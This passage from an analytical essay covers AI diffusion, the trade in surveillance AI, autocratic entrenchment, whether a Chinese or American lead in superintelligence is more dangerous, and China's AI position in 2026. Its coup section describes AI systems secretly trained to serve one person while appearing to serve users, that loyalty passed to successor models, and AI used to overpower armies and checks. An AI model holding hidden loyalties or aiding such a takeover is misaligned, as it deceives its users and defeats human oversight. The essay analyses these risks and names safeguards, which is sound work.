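The gap between North and South, which Microsoft describes as widening, has grown in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. If the South continues to gain 0.8 points a quarter, it will reach the North's early 2025 level in the second half of 2028, a little over three years later. That lag would be shorter than it was for the internet, but still very long compared with an intelligence explosion that lasts months.

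Internet access accounts for much of the difference in AI use between the Global North and South. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Among those online, roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South used AI in the first quarter of 2026. New models can remove other obstacles without local investment. Microsoft attributes part of the rapid growth in South Korea and Japan to models that handle Korean and Japanese better.

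The figures also don't yet include some newer AI services, and Microsoft expects China's figure in particular to rise when it adds them, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. Somebody who asked one question counts the same as somebody who uses AI all day. Anthropic's Economic Index, which measures how much people use Claude, showed a much larger gap between countries in September 2025. People in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's working-age population, while people in Nigeria used it 0.2 times as much.

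Autocracy doesn't seem to prevent adoption. Iran, Laos, Belarus, Vietnam, Cambodia and Russia are among the 15 countries where Microsoft found the share of people using AI had grown fastest since the first half of 2025, with increases of about 25% to 31%. However, the figures mostly cover ordinary people using chatbots and don't show what the police and the army have bought.

### Trade in surveillance AI

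Governments' purchases are harder to count because many are secret. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled a database of publicly reported deals for facial recognition and similar technology. They began with the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report, then searched the websites and news coverage of thousands of surveillance companies. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold to customers in 136 countries. Chinese companies made 250 of the sales and American companies made 215.

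Most of the analysis covers the 100 largest economies. Beraja and colleagues divided them into mature democracies and a second group of autocracies and weak democracies.

| Average number of deals per buying country | 48 mature democracies | 52 autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies, partly because they are richer. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics, and adjusted for the size of each economy and its distance from the seller. After these adjustments, autocracies and weak democracies were slightly more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI. China's sales were tilted towards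 these countries by about 22 percentage points, while American sales showed no clear tilt.

Three of the 23 American companies in the database had restricted such sales, which might have pushed autocrats towards Chinese suppliers. But China's sales were already skewed towards autocrats before 2018, when Microsoft introduced the first of these restrictions.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a purchase rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. These estimates are imprecise, and some fall just short of statistical significance. But Beraja and colleagues found no similar rise in purchases of American surveillance AI or in purchases by mature democracies. Imports of Chinese weapons followed much the same pattern.

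Among the autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later had less free and fair elections. Only one of the 21 countries with above-median purchases became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. This sample is too small to settle much, because even if the purchases had no effect, there would be about an 11% chance that at most one of the six new democracies would be in the high-purchase group.

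The study doesn't show that cameras caused elections to get worse. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a ruler who has decided to tighten control may buy cameras, import weapons and harass the opposition at the same time. Elections also got worse in countries that bought American surveillance AI during unrest, although that estimate is less precise. If only Chinese sales were banned, buyers might therefore just switch to another supplier.

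The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and they list deals without showing whether anyone used the equipment well. They also group weak democracies with dictatorships, very few of which were totalitarian. The study therefore supports the claim that surveillance tools reach governments with a motive to misuse them, but it is much weaker evidence about whether those tools can make a regime permanent.

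Beraja and colleagues knew the value of only about 5% of the deals, and among those the median Chinese deal was worth $22.5 million. Leicht's joint frontier model would cost about 22,000 times as much. Almost any government could therefore afford a surveillance system, including the vast majority that could not afford to compete with the leading AI developers.

### Whether wide diffusion protects freedom

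Countries with AI comparable to the leading country's can resist domination, because they can find weaknesses in their own networks before an attacker does, develop similar weapons and threaten to retaliate. This does not guarantee freedom within those countries, since dictators get the same tools.

Citizens could also use AI to share information and organise. But the government controls the cameras, police files and telephone networks, and it can force companies to hand over their data. Those advantages matter even if everybody has the same model. Widespread access to AI seems more likely to preserve freedom in countries that already have independent courts and a free press than to create it in a dictatorship.

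The tools of domestic control are also likely to spread first, because a state can control its population with any AI better than its domestic opponents have, but needs AI nearly as good as the leading country's to defend itagainst that country. For example, a two-year-old model might be good enough to search millions of private messages for signs of dissent, but useless against the leading country's newest cyberweapons. Partial adoption could therefore be worse than very little or very wide adoption, because many dictators could entrench themselves while few countries could resist the leading one.

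A dictator who depends on foreign technology isn't completely secure. The supplier might spy on him, refuse to repair his equipment or disable it during an uprising. Regimes that buy the same system would also share its weaknesses, so a method of evading surveillance in one country might work in all the others. Open weights reduce the risk of being cut off, since a government can run a downloaded model on its own computers.

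Open models also leave less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht points out that if free models stayed four months behind the frontier, American defenders would have only four months before terrorists and hostile states had the same abilities.

A fast takeoff weakens the case for diffusion much more. If the takeoff lasted six months, other countries might learn the methods or steal the weights in time, but a data centre they started on the first day would still be a year or more from completion at the end.

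Slow manufacturing would give countries that are behind in AI some extra time. Leicht notes that if a new product takes 24 months to reach the market anyway, a competitor may not lose much by learning how to make it a few months later. The lead becomes more valuable once automated factories can build and test new designs quickly. Slow manufacturing also wouldn't protect anyone from cyberattacks.

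The same objection is weaker for domestic entrenchment. A dictator who gets no AI tools during a six-month takeoff could still buy them five years later, unless the leading country prevented the sale or removed him from power.

Governments could try to limit entrenchment by banning exports of surveillance systems while still letting other countries buy general-purpose AI, which would help allies compete with the leading country. But a model that can summarise a company's emails can also search a population's emails for criticism of the government, so the ban would work best for cameras and other specialised equipment.

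## Whether it matters which state leads

A ban on surveillance exports doesn't restrain the country that builds the best AI, because that country doesn't need to import anything. If one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, what happens to everyone else depends on what its government chooses to do. Many American writers think a Chinese government would be much more dangerous in that position than an American one. Others reply that AI could turn any government into a tyranny, even a democracy.

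### The case for treating a Chinese lead as worse

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness*' chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that it matters which state leads. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he ranks the groups he most fears will use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because China, more than any other country, combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with competitive AI come second, followed by other undemocratic countries with large data centres and then AI companies.

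Amodei has a commercial interest in the question. He wants the United States to stop selling chips and chipmaking tools to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. His commercial interest is a good reason to check his premises, but it doesn't make them false.

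The argument needs four premises:

1. China is already a one-party autocracy with mass surveillance.
2. AI would remove the remaining limits on the party's power at home.
3. A large enough lead would give China a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The party would use that advantage to extend its rule abroad.

The first is the easiest to defend. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the V-Dem Institute's annual survey, places China among the countries with the lowest scores for liberal democracy, alongside North Korea and Myanmar. But Saudi Arabia is in the same group, so a very low score doesn't make a country totalitarian. Most Chinese people have far more freedom in their work and private lives than they had under Mao. The treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang comes much closer to total control and shows what the Communist Party is willing to do when it feels threatened.

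Both writers support the second premise by pointing out that machines, unlike soldiers and police, wouldn't refuse orders. Amodei imagines drones that follow every citizen, and surveillance that identifies people who disagree with the government even if they have never said so. He also fears personal AI agents that get to know people over several years and gradually change their opinions.

Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome inside China. A regime doesn't need the best AI to entrench itself at home, so a Chinese lead matters mainly for the third and fourth premises.

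### What AI has done for autocrats so far

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether facial recognition helps Chinese police prevent unrest, and whether police contracts make AI companies more innovative. It combined records of local unrest, government purchases and software registered by facial-recognition companies. The data cover 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

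After unrest, local police bought more facial recognition, mostly within three months, and more high-resolution cameras. Police forces that acquired more AI went on to hire fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The places with the most AI could therefore have the most unrest even if AI reduces it. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which the police can't control. Weather favourable to protest led to less unrest in places where the police had already acquired more AI than in places where they had less. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so the result probably isn't just due to richer or more modern cities having fewer protests.

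The contracts also helped the companies. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten (48.6%) more software products than it otherwise would have, including some for commercial customers. The contracts tripled the likelihood that a company would start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, which challenges the common view that autocracy holds back advanced technology. But facial recognition may be a special case because it needs data like police photographs, which are much less useful to a company training a language model to write software.

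The study doesn't show that AI keeps the Communist Party in power, and Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability depends mainly on AI yet. The study also relies on reports of unrest. A police force with better surveillance might be better at keeping protests out of the news, which would make the technology look more effective than it is.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, think AI is good at finding a person the police already suspect but poor at predicting which ordinary citizens will cause trouble. Any predictive system needs a threshold for labelling someone a risk. If the threshold is low, the police harass innocent people, who may turn against the government, and if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

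Their main example is China's pandemic health code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status and restricted where people with the wrong colour could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, people in many cities demonstrated against the pandemic controls, some holding up blank sheets of paper so that there was nothing to censor. On 7 December the government abruptly relaxed the controls, while the police detained some protesters.

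The 2022 protests are compatible with the results in *AI-tocracy*. Facial recognition can make a local protest less likely and still fail to prevent protests when people across the country share a grievance. The protests also took place after the period the study covers. Although they forced the government to change a policy, they did not come close to removing it.

### Whether better AI would remove these limits

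Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the dilemma would persist however good AI becomes, because dissidents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials distort the data.

The first reason is arithmetic. In one of their examples, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. They say no amount of processing power can change this, but a lower error rate would change it a great deal. The table assumes the system finds all ten.

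| Share of innocent people flagged by mistake | Innocent people flagged per million | Chance that a flagged person is a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

In a country of 1.4 billion people, these error rates would produce about 14 million, 140,000 and 14,000 false alarms. Human investigators couldn't examine 14 million people properly, but AI investigators might read every message those people had ever sent. That would clear many of the innocent, as long as the second examination didn't repeat the mistakes of the first.

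Some errors would remain because the information needed to avoid them doesn't exist. If two people behave identically today and only one of them will join a protest next month, perhaps after the police arrest her brother, no system can tell them apart in advance. A ruler could respond by watching both of them closely, which is much cheaper with machines than with human police.

People would also find it harder to adapt to surveillance. They can use coded language, leave their phones at home or wear masks, and at present it takes the authorities time to catch up. AI that learned new slang within hours would shorten that delay. It would still have trouble with people who stopped talking about politics. Citizens who pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, also mislead the ruler about how unpopular he is. Aschenbrenner expects near-perfect lie detection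 to solve this problem for dictators, but nobody has built such a detector, and there may be no reliable physical sign of disloyalty.

Automation might do most to fix the third problem. Local officials hide protests or exaggerate threats, depending on what their superiors want to hear. AI officials would have less reason to do this because they would have no careers to protect. But a dictator could recreate the problem by training his systems to avoid unwelcome answers. A model trained on censored text and corrected whenever it criticises the leader may be a poor guide to whether people hate him.

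All three limits concern information, and a government with enough force can survive with bad information. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how women in Iran kept defying the dress code despite cameras that could identify them, and how millions of people joined the uprising of January 2026. They say the regime survived through extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded thirty thousand. Surveillance failed, as they argue, but the regime survived because enough armed men were willing to shoot. A ruler with an army of obedient machines wouldn't depend on that willingness.

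More capable AI would probably weaken these limits without removing them, and autonomous weapons would make the remaining ones less dangerous to the ruler. The evidence from facial recognition doesn't show how far this would go, because no government has yet replaced its police and army with machines. The limits are therefore a stronger reason to doubt entrenchment in the next few years than to doubt it after an intelligence explosion.

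### From repression at home to rule abroad

On the third premise, Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000. He thinks a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were rapid.

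He also expects the leader to be able to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons before they could use them, for example by using better sensors to find submarines and tiny drones to sabotage missiles. Amodei is less sure, but he considers it too risky to rely on nuclear deterrence, and suggests that a country might take over others through surveillance and propaganda alone, without doing anything that would clearly justify a nuclear response.

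If a rival has 200 nuclear warheads and an attack destroys 99% of them, two are left, enough to destroy two cities. The leading state would also have to govern the countries it had defeated. In 2003, the United States overthrew the Iraqi government within weeks, then fought insurgents for years. Robotic police could make an occupation much easier, but the leading state would have to build enough of them to police several billion people.

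The fourth premise, that the party would want to rule other countries, has the weakest support. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone. He fears the worst because of its record, which includes the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong's freedoms and the threat to conquer Taiwan. But the Chinese government regards Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Taiwan as Chinese territory. The party's record is therefore good evidence of how it would treat people under its rule, but much weaker evidence that it wants to rule France or Brazil.

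A government's repression at home is generally a poor predictor of whether it will try to conquer other countries. Franco repressed Spaniards for decades without trying to take over Europe, while Britain and France held vast empires as parliamentary democracies. Totalitarian states have a worse record of conquest. Nazi Germany tried to conquer Europe, and Stalin imposed his system on much of it. If AI first helped the Chinese government become totalitarian at home, the fourth premise would be more plausible than it is today.

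The Chinese government officially rejects such ambitions. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged major countries not to seek absolute military advantage or use AI to pursue hegemony. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 asks countries that supply AI to respect the sovereignty of the countries that buy it, and opposes using AI to interfere in their internal affairs. Yan Xuetong, a prominent Chinese scholar of international relations, thinks a leading power should practise what he calls humane authority, which other states accept because the leading power behaves morally.

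Such statements are easy to make, and a country that expects to be behind has an obvious reason to oppose anyone else's military advantage. They may still be some evidence of what the government wants. The emphasis on sovereignty protects governments from foreign interference but does nothing for the people they rule. Even if China followed these principles to the letter, it could let every friendly dictator entrench himself and sell him the equipment to do it. Its official position is much more compatible with many cases of domestic entrenchment than with one world empire.

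A government without imperial ambitions might still decide to dominate others out of fear. If its lead would last only six months, it would have to act before rivals caught up or accept that they might one day threaten it. The Chinese Communist Party might also fear the example that free countries set for its own citizens, as Caplan's argument about coexistence suggests.

But a state that fears rival AI could restrict it without controlling foreigners' private lives. China could send inspectors to every large data centre in the world and otherwise leave other countries' parliaments and newspapers alone. It would hold immense power over those countries without imposing totalitarian rule, though it could later decide to use that power for something else. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead in a similar way, to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. Either leader would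 therefore be tempted to restrict everyone else's AI.

### Why an American lead might not be safe

Until now, every coup has needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow illegal orders, and officials have to keep working for whoever gave them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- **Open loyalty to one leader:** a head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal.
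- **Secret loyalty:** someone at an AI company trains a system to serve him while it appears to serve its users. If the army then buys the system, it buys his agents too, and a system that helps to train its successors could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else has much weaker systems.

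Davidson says in Wiblin's *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025) that such people could take power by turning an existing army against the government, building their own armed force or, if already in office, gradually dismantling the checks on their power.

The country with the leading AI companies is especially exposed to secret loyalties and exclusive access, because the people who train the best systems work there. A fast takeoff would make exclusive access more valuable, because a group that hid its best model for a few months would gain a much larger lead over its opponents. China would face the same risks if it led. A coup there might replace the party's rule with one man's, and there would be no independent courts or journalists to expose the plot.

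Companies and governments can make such coups harder by training military systems to refuse illegal orders, letting outsiders examine models for hidden loyalties, and giving rival institutions access to the same AI. This should be easier in a democracy than in a one-party state. But if American laboratories lock down their secrets, as Aschenbrenner demands, outsiders could find it harder to check what a system will do and for whom.

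A more radical argument is that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, whichever country built it. Constitutional checks work because no institution can defeat all the others by force. If the head of an American project refused to hand over a superintelligent system, Congress could pass a law and the president could send troops, but neither would help if the system could defeat the army. Democracy would then survive only if the person controlling the system chose to preserve it.

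This shows that democracy would be at the controller's mercy, but not that it would end, because the controller might leave elections alone. The argument also assumes that one person controls the system. Several institutions could restrain one another if each held part of the access codes or had a system of similar strength. Progress would also have to be slow enough that the newest system couldn't overpower all the copies of the previous one. Otherwise, a democracy would depend on developers training the system to refuse orders that violate people's rights, and any mistake in that training might be impossible to correct.

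Democracy could also decay without a coup. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that elites have tolerated democracy and public education partly because they needed the population to work and fight. He notes that industrial countries built welfare states to prevent revolution. If machines did the work and the fighting, rulers would lose this reason to share power. Carvalho describes this as an unlikely extreme. People also defend their rights out of habit and conviction, and voters could pass laws to protect their power before their labour lost its value.

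In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) thinks that neither democracies nor authoritarian governments will be able to hold autonomous AI to account, and that people who fear AI in the wrong hands miss this shared danger. If he is right, which state leads matters less. But a government that can't control its AI also can't rely on it for totalitarian rule.

Amodei puts democracies second on his list because AI tools need so few people to operate them. He thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation in public places. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' loyalties. He wants democracies to ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright.

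Democracies already use some of the technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems, including American number-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Chinese predictive policing platform. It found the same features that make abuse possible in both democracies and autocracies, such as police access to administrative data, gaps in regulation, and staff who ignored the rules for human oversight. The researchers had expected these features to differ greatly. They chose systems that were already controversial and didn't measure how much harm each one did, so the study can't show that a number-plate reader in Texas is as dangerous as the platform in Xinjiang. It does suggest that a would-be American autocrat would not have to build everything from scratch.

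### Democratic decline in the United States

The United States is also less democratic than it was when Aschenbrenner published his essay in 2024. Nord and colleagues no longer classify it as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years, and find that its level of democracy has fallen back to where it was in 1965. Their measure of how well Congress constrains the president fell by a third in 2025 alone and is at its lowest in more than a century. Elections have stayed stable so far, and Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) notes that V-Dem still counts the country as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections.

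V-Dem's scores depend on the judgements of experts, who may overreact to dramatic events. A single year's decline can also be reversed. Even if the scores are right, the United States remains much more democratic than China, where voters can't remove the ruling party.

The kind of decline matters more here than the overall score. A president who tried to make the army's AI obey him personally would first have to get past Congress and the courts, and V-Dem finds the greatest decline in Congress. Elections are a slower check. Americans elect a new Congress every two years, so a six-month takeoff that began at a random time would have about a one in four chance of including a congressional election. A ten-year takeoff would include at least five.

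### If the government changes during takeoff

A country that is democratic when takeoff begins may not be democratic when takeoff ends. An autocracy can also liberalize, as the Soviet Union did under Gorbachev. At the end of 2025, Nord and colleagues counted 44 of 179 countries as becoming more autocratic and 18 as becoming more democratic.

Suppose that a government with a decisive strategic advantage has a 50% chance of imposing totalitarian rule on the world if it is autocratic at the end of takeoff, and a 5% chance if it is democratic. If governments never changed, a Chinese lead would be ten times as dangerous as an American one. Now suppose that China has a 10% chance of becoming a democracy during takeoff.

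| Chance that the United States becomes an autocracy during takeoff | Danger if China leads | Danger if the United States leads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.5% | 5% | 9.1 |
| 15% | 45.5% | 11.8% | 3.9 |
| 40% | 45.5% | 23% | 2.0 |

These numbers are all invented. They show that a Chinese lead can remain worse even under quite pessimistic assumptions about American democracy, but how much worse depends heavily on those assumptions. They also leave out differences between autocracies. An American president who seized power might only want to stay in office and get rich, or might need harsher controls than the Chinese Communist Party does because Americans are used to being free.

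Takeoff speed has two opposing effects on these chances. A slow takeoff leaves more time for ordinary political change. If a democracy had a 2% chance of becoming an autocracy in any given year, the risk would be 1% over six months and 18% over ten years. But a fast takeoff could make each month much more dangerous by giving a few people overwhelming power before anyone has written rules for it.

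### The probability in dispute

Most of the disagreement is about how likely a state with a decisive strategic advantage would be to impose totalitarian rule on the rest of the world. Aschenbrenner and Amodei think this is much more likely if that state is China. People who expect superintelligence to end democracy by default think it is likely whichever state leads.

A forecast depends more on which country leads when the probability of a totalitarian outcome differs more between a Chinese lead and a US lead. If that probability is 45.5% for China and 5% for the United States, raising the chance that China leads from 20% to 50% raises the total risk from about 13% to 25%. If it is 45.5% for China and 23% for the United States, the total risk is higher, but the same change raises it by less, from 27.5% to about 34%.

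Nobody can estimate either probability from past cases, because no state has ever held such an advantage. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, which was weaker and shorter than the advantage these writers have in mind. For China, the main uncertainty is whether a party that demands obedience at home would want to govern foreigners when it could disarm them instead. For the United States, it is whether Congress, the courts and the companies that build AI could still stop a president, or one another, once the army no longer needed soldiers.

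## China's position in late 2026

American companies build the best AI models and own most of the chips that run them. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, manufactures far more goods and installs almost nine times as many industrial robots. The assumption in many scenarios that China leads in AI, or soon will, is hard to defend if takeoff starts soon and depends mainly on software. It is more plausible if takeoff starts later or depends on factories and power stations.

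### How far behind Chinese models are

From 2023 to the end of 2025, an American model always had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found similar gaps in 2026. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026) and a newer Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry examined GLM-5.2's successor for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

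| Chinese model | Ability tested | American models with similar results | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

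DeepSeek's own tests made V4 Pro look only two months behind. CAISI got a different answer partly because it used questions that developers couldn't have trained on. In one private test, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to be ahead, but it chose its tests before it knew the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6 at hacking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's finding that open models now trail by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

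Even in Moonshot AI's own published results, the Beijing company's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 tests (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Some people thought in July that K3 had closed the gap, and it did beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). It ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index that month and ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

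Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could build attacks using 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models built attacks that could run any code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. This gap matters for global domination because cyberattacks are probably the fastest way to turn a lead in AI into force.

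Other analysts describe the two countries as nearly level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap on LiveBench, a set of tests on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4.

Two models can have similar scores despite a large difference in ability if the questions are easy. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. DeepSeek V4 Pro should therefore succeed 88% of the time on tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, but only 7% of the time on tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

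The gap may have widened in the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives an estimate of up to nine months. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so not all of this difference is new.

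### What the lag in open models measures

Several of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. This is an imperfect measure of China's lag, though people often treat the two as the same because the best open models are mostly Chinese. Chinese companies keep some models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025, and a better American open model would shrink the open-closed gap without bringing China closer to the frontier.

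The open-weight lag is most useful for estimating the chance of domestic entrenchment, because it shows how advanced a model any dictator can download. It is less useful for estimating the chance of global domination, because it leaves out models that a company has finished but not released, and it doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run.

The apparent gap between leaders and followers also depends on which tests people use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark is a product of its era and that no fixed set should be used to judge all models. Once the leaders score close to 100% on an old test, followers will seem to catch up even if the leaders are still improving just as fast.

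The lag also doesn't show how quickly China could progress alone. In September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of copying capabilities from American models through distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on this. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation, since a distilled model can seem close to the original on common tasks but lack its rarer skills.

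If the accusation is right, the seven-month lag partly reflects the time it takes to copy an American model. China might be much further behind without American models to copy.

### Chips and memory

American data centres held about five times as much AI supercomputer capacity as Chinese ones in 2025, and the gap in new chips is even larger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips would together provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei expects to make more chips each year, but Nvidia's output is growing faster. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, so China's total is somewhat higher.

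Huawei designs its Ascend chips, and the Shanghai company SMIC manufactures most of them. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026.

SMIC's main problem is lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. SMIC therefore uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

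Memory may be an even tighter limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, China's main producer of computer memory, could make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs. Huawei stockpiled foreign memory before the United States restricted exports in December 2024, but that stock will eventually run out.

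### Export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has both tightened and loosened the rules since. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. A rule issued in January 2026 limited these sales to half the volume Nvidia sold to American customers.

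By November 2026, the US Commerce Department was again tightening its rules, making it harder for Chinese companies to keep renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) has delayed new GLM models because it has fewer chips, according to Tom's Hardware, while data centres in the region have more capacity than they can rent out. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips.

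Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks Chinese companies' skill at getting more out of weaker hardware casts doubt on the long-term American lead. Better software does let a country do more with each chip, which helps China reach a given level of ability sooner. But it doesn't remove the American advantage, because Chinese developers publish many of their methods and American companies can use them on five times as much hardware.

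### Money and researchers

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to AI Index figures reported by Caixin Global. The previous edition of the Index gave 2024 totals of $109.1 billion for the United States and $9.3 billion for China. These totals exclude most government funding and what large companies spend from their own profits. ByteDance, which created TikTok, reportedly planned to spend about $23 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion in 2025.

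Chinese AI companies also earn much less than American ones. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Lea thinks the Chinese industry might stay unprofitable until 2030, because it has over 1,100 language models and their developers are fighting a price war.

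China trains many AI researchers but loses some of the best to the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and give researchers fewer chips for their experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek employed about a twentieth as many people as Anthropic.

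Qian also doubts that China's large population gives it better training data. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and companies such as WeChat's owner don't share what their users write. Developers now rely more on later stages of training, which need specialised tasks rather than ordinary text. China's industry for producing those tasks is younger than the American one.

### Electricity, factories and robots

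China's advantages are in physical industry. The figures below come from national energy agencies, the World Bank and the International Federation of Robotics.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, 2024 | About 10,000 TWh | About 4,400 TWh |
| Generating capacity added, 2024 | About 430 GW | About 50 GW |
| Share of world manufacturing, 2023 | About 28% | About 17% |
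| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 295,000 | 34,000 |
| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | About 2 million | About 0.4 million |

Qian points out that Chinese industry uses almost two thirds of the country's electricity and that China generates less per person than the United States. These facts matter less than how quickly China can build more power stations. Her stronger objection is that extra electricity is of little use to an AI developer without chips.

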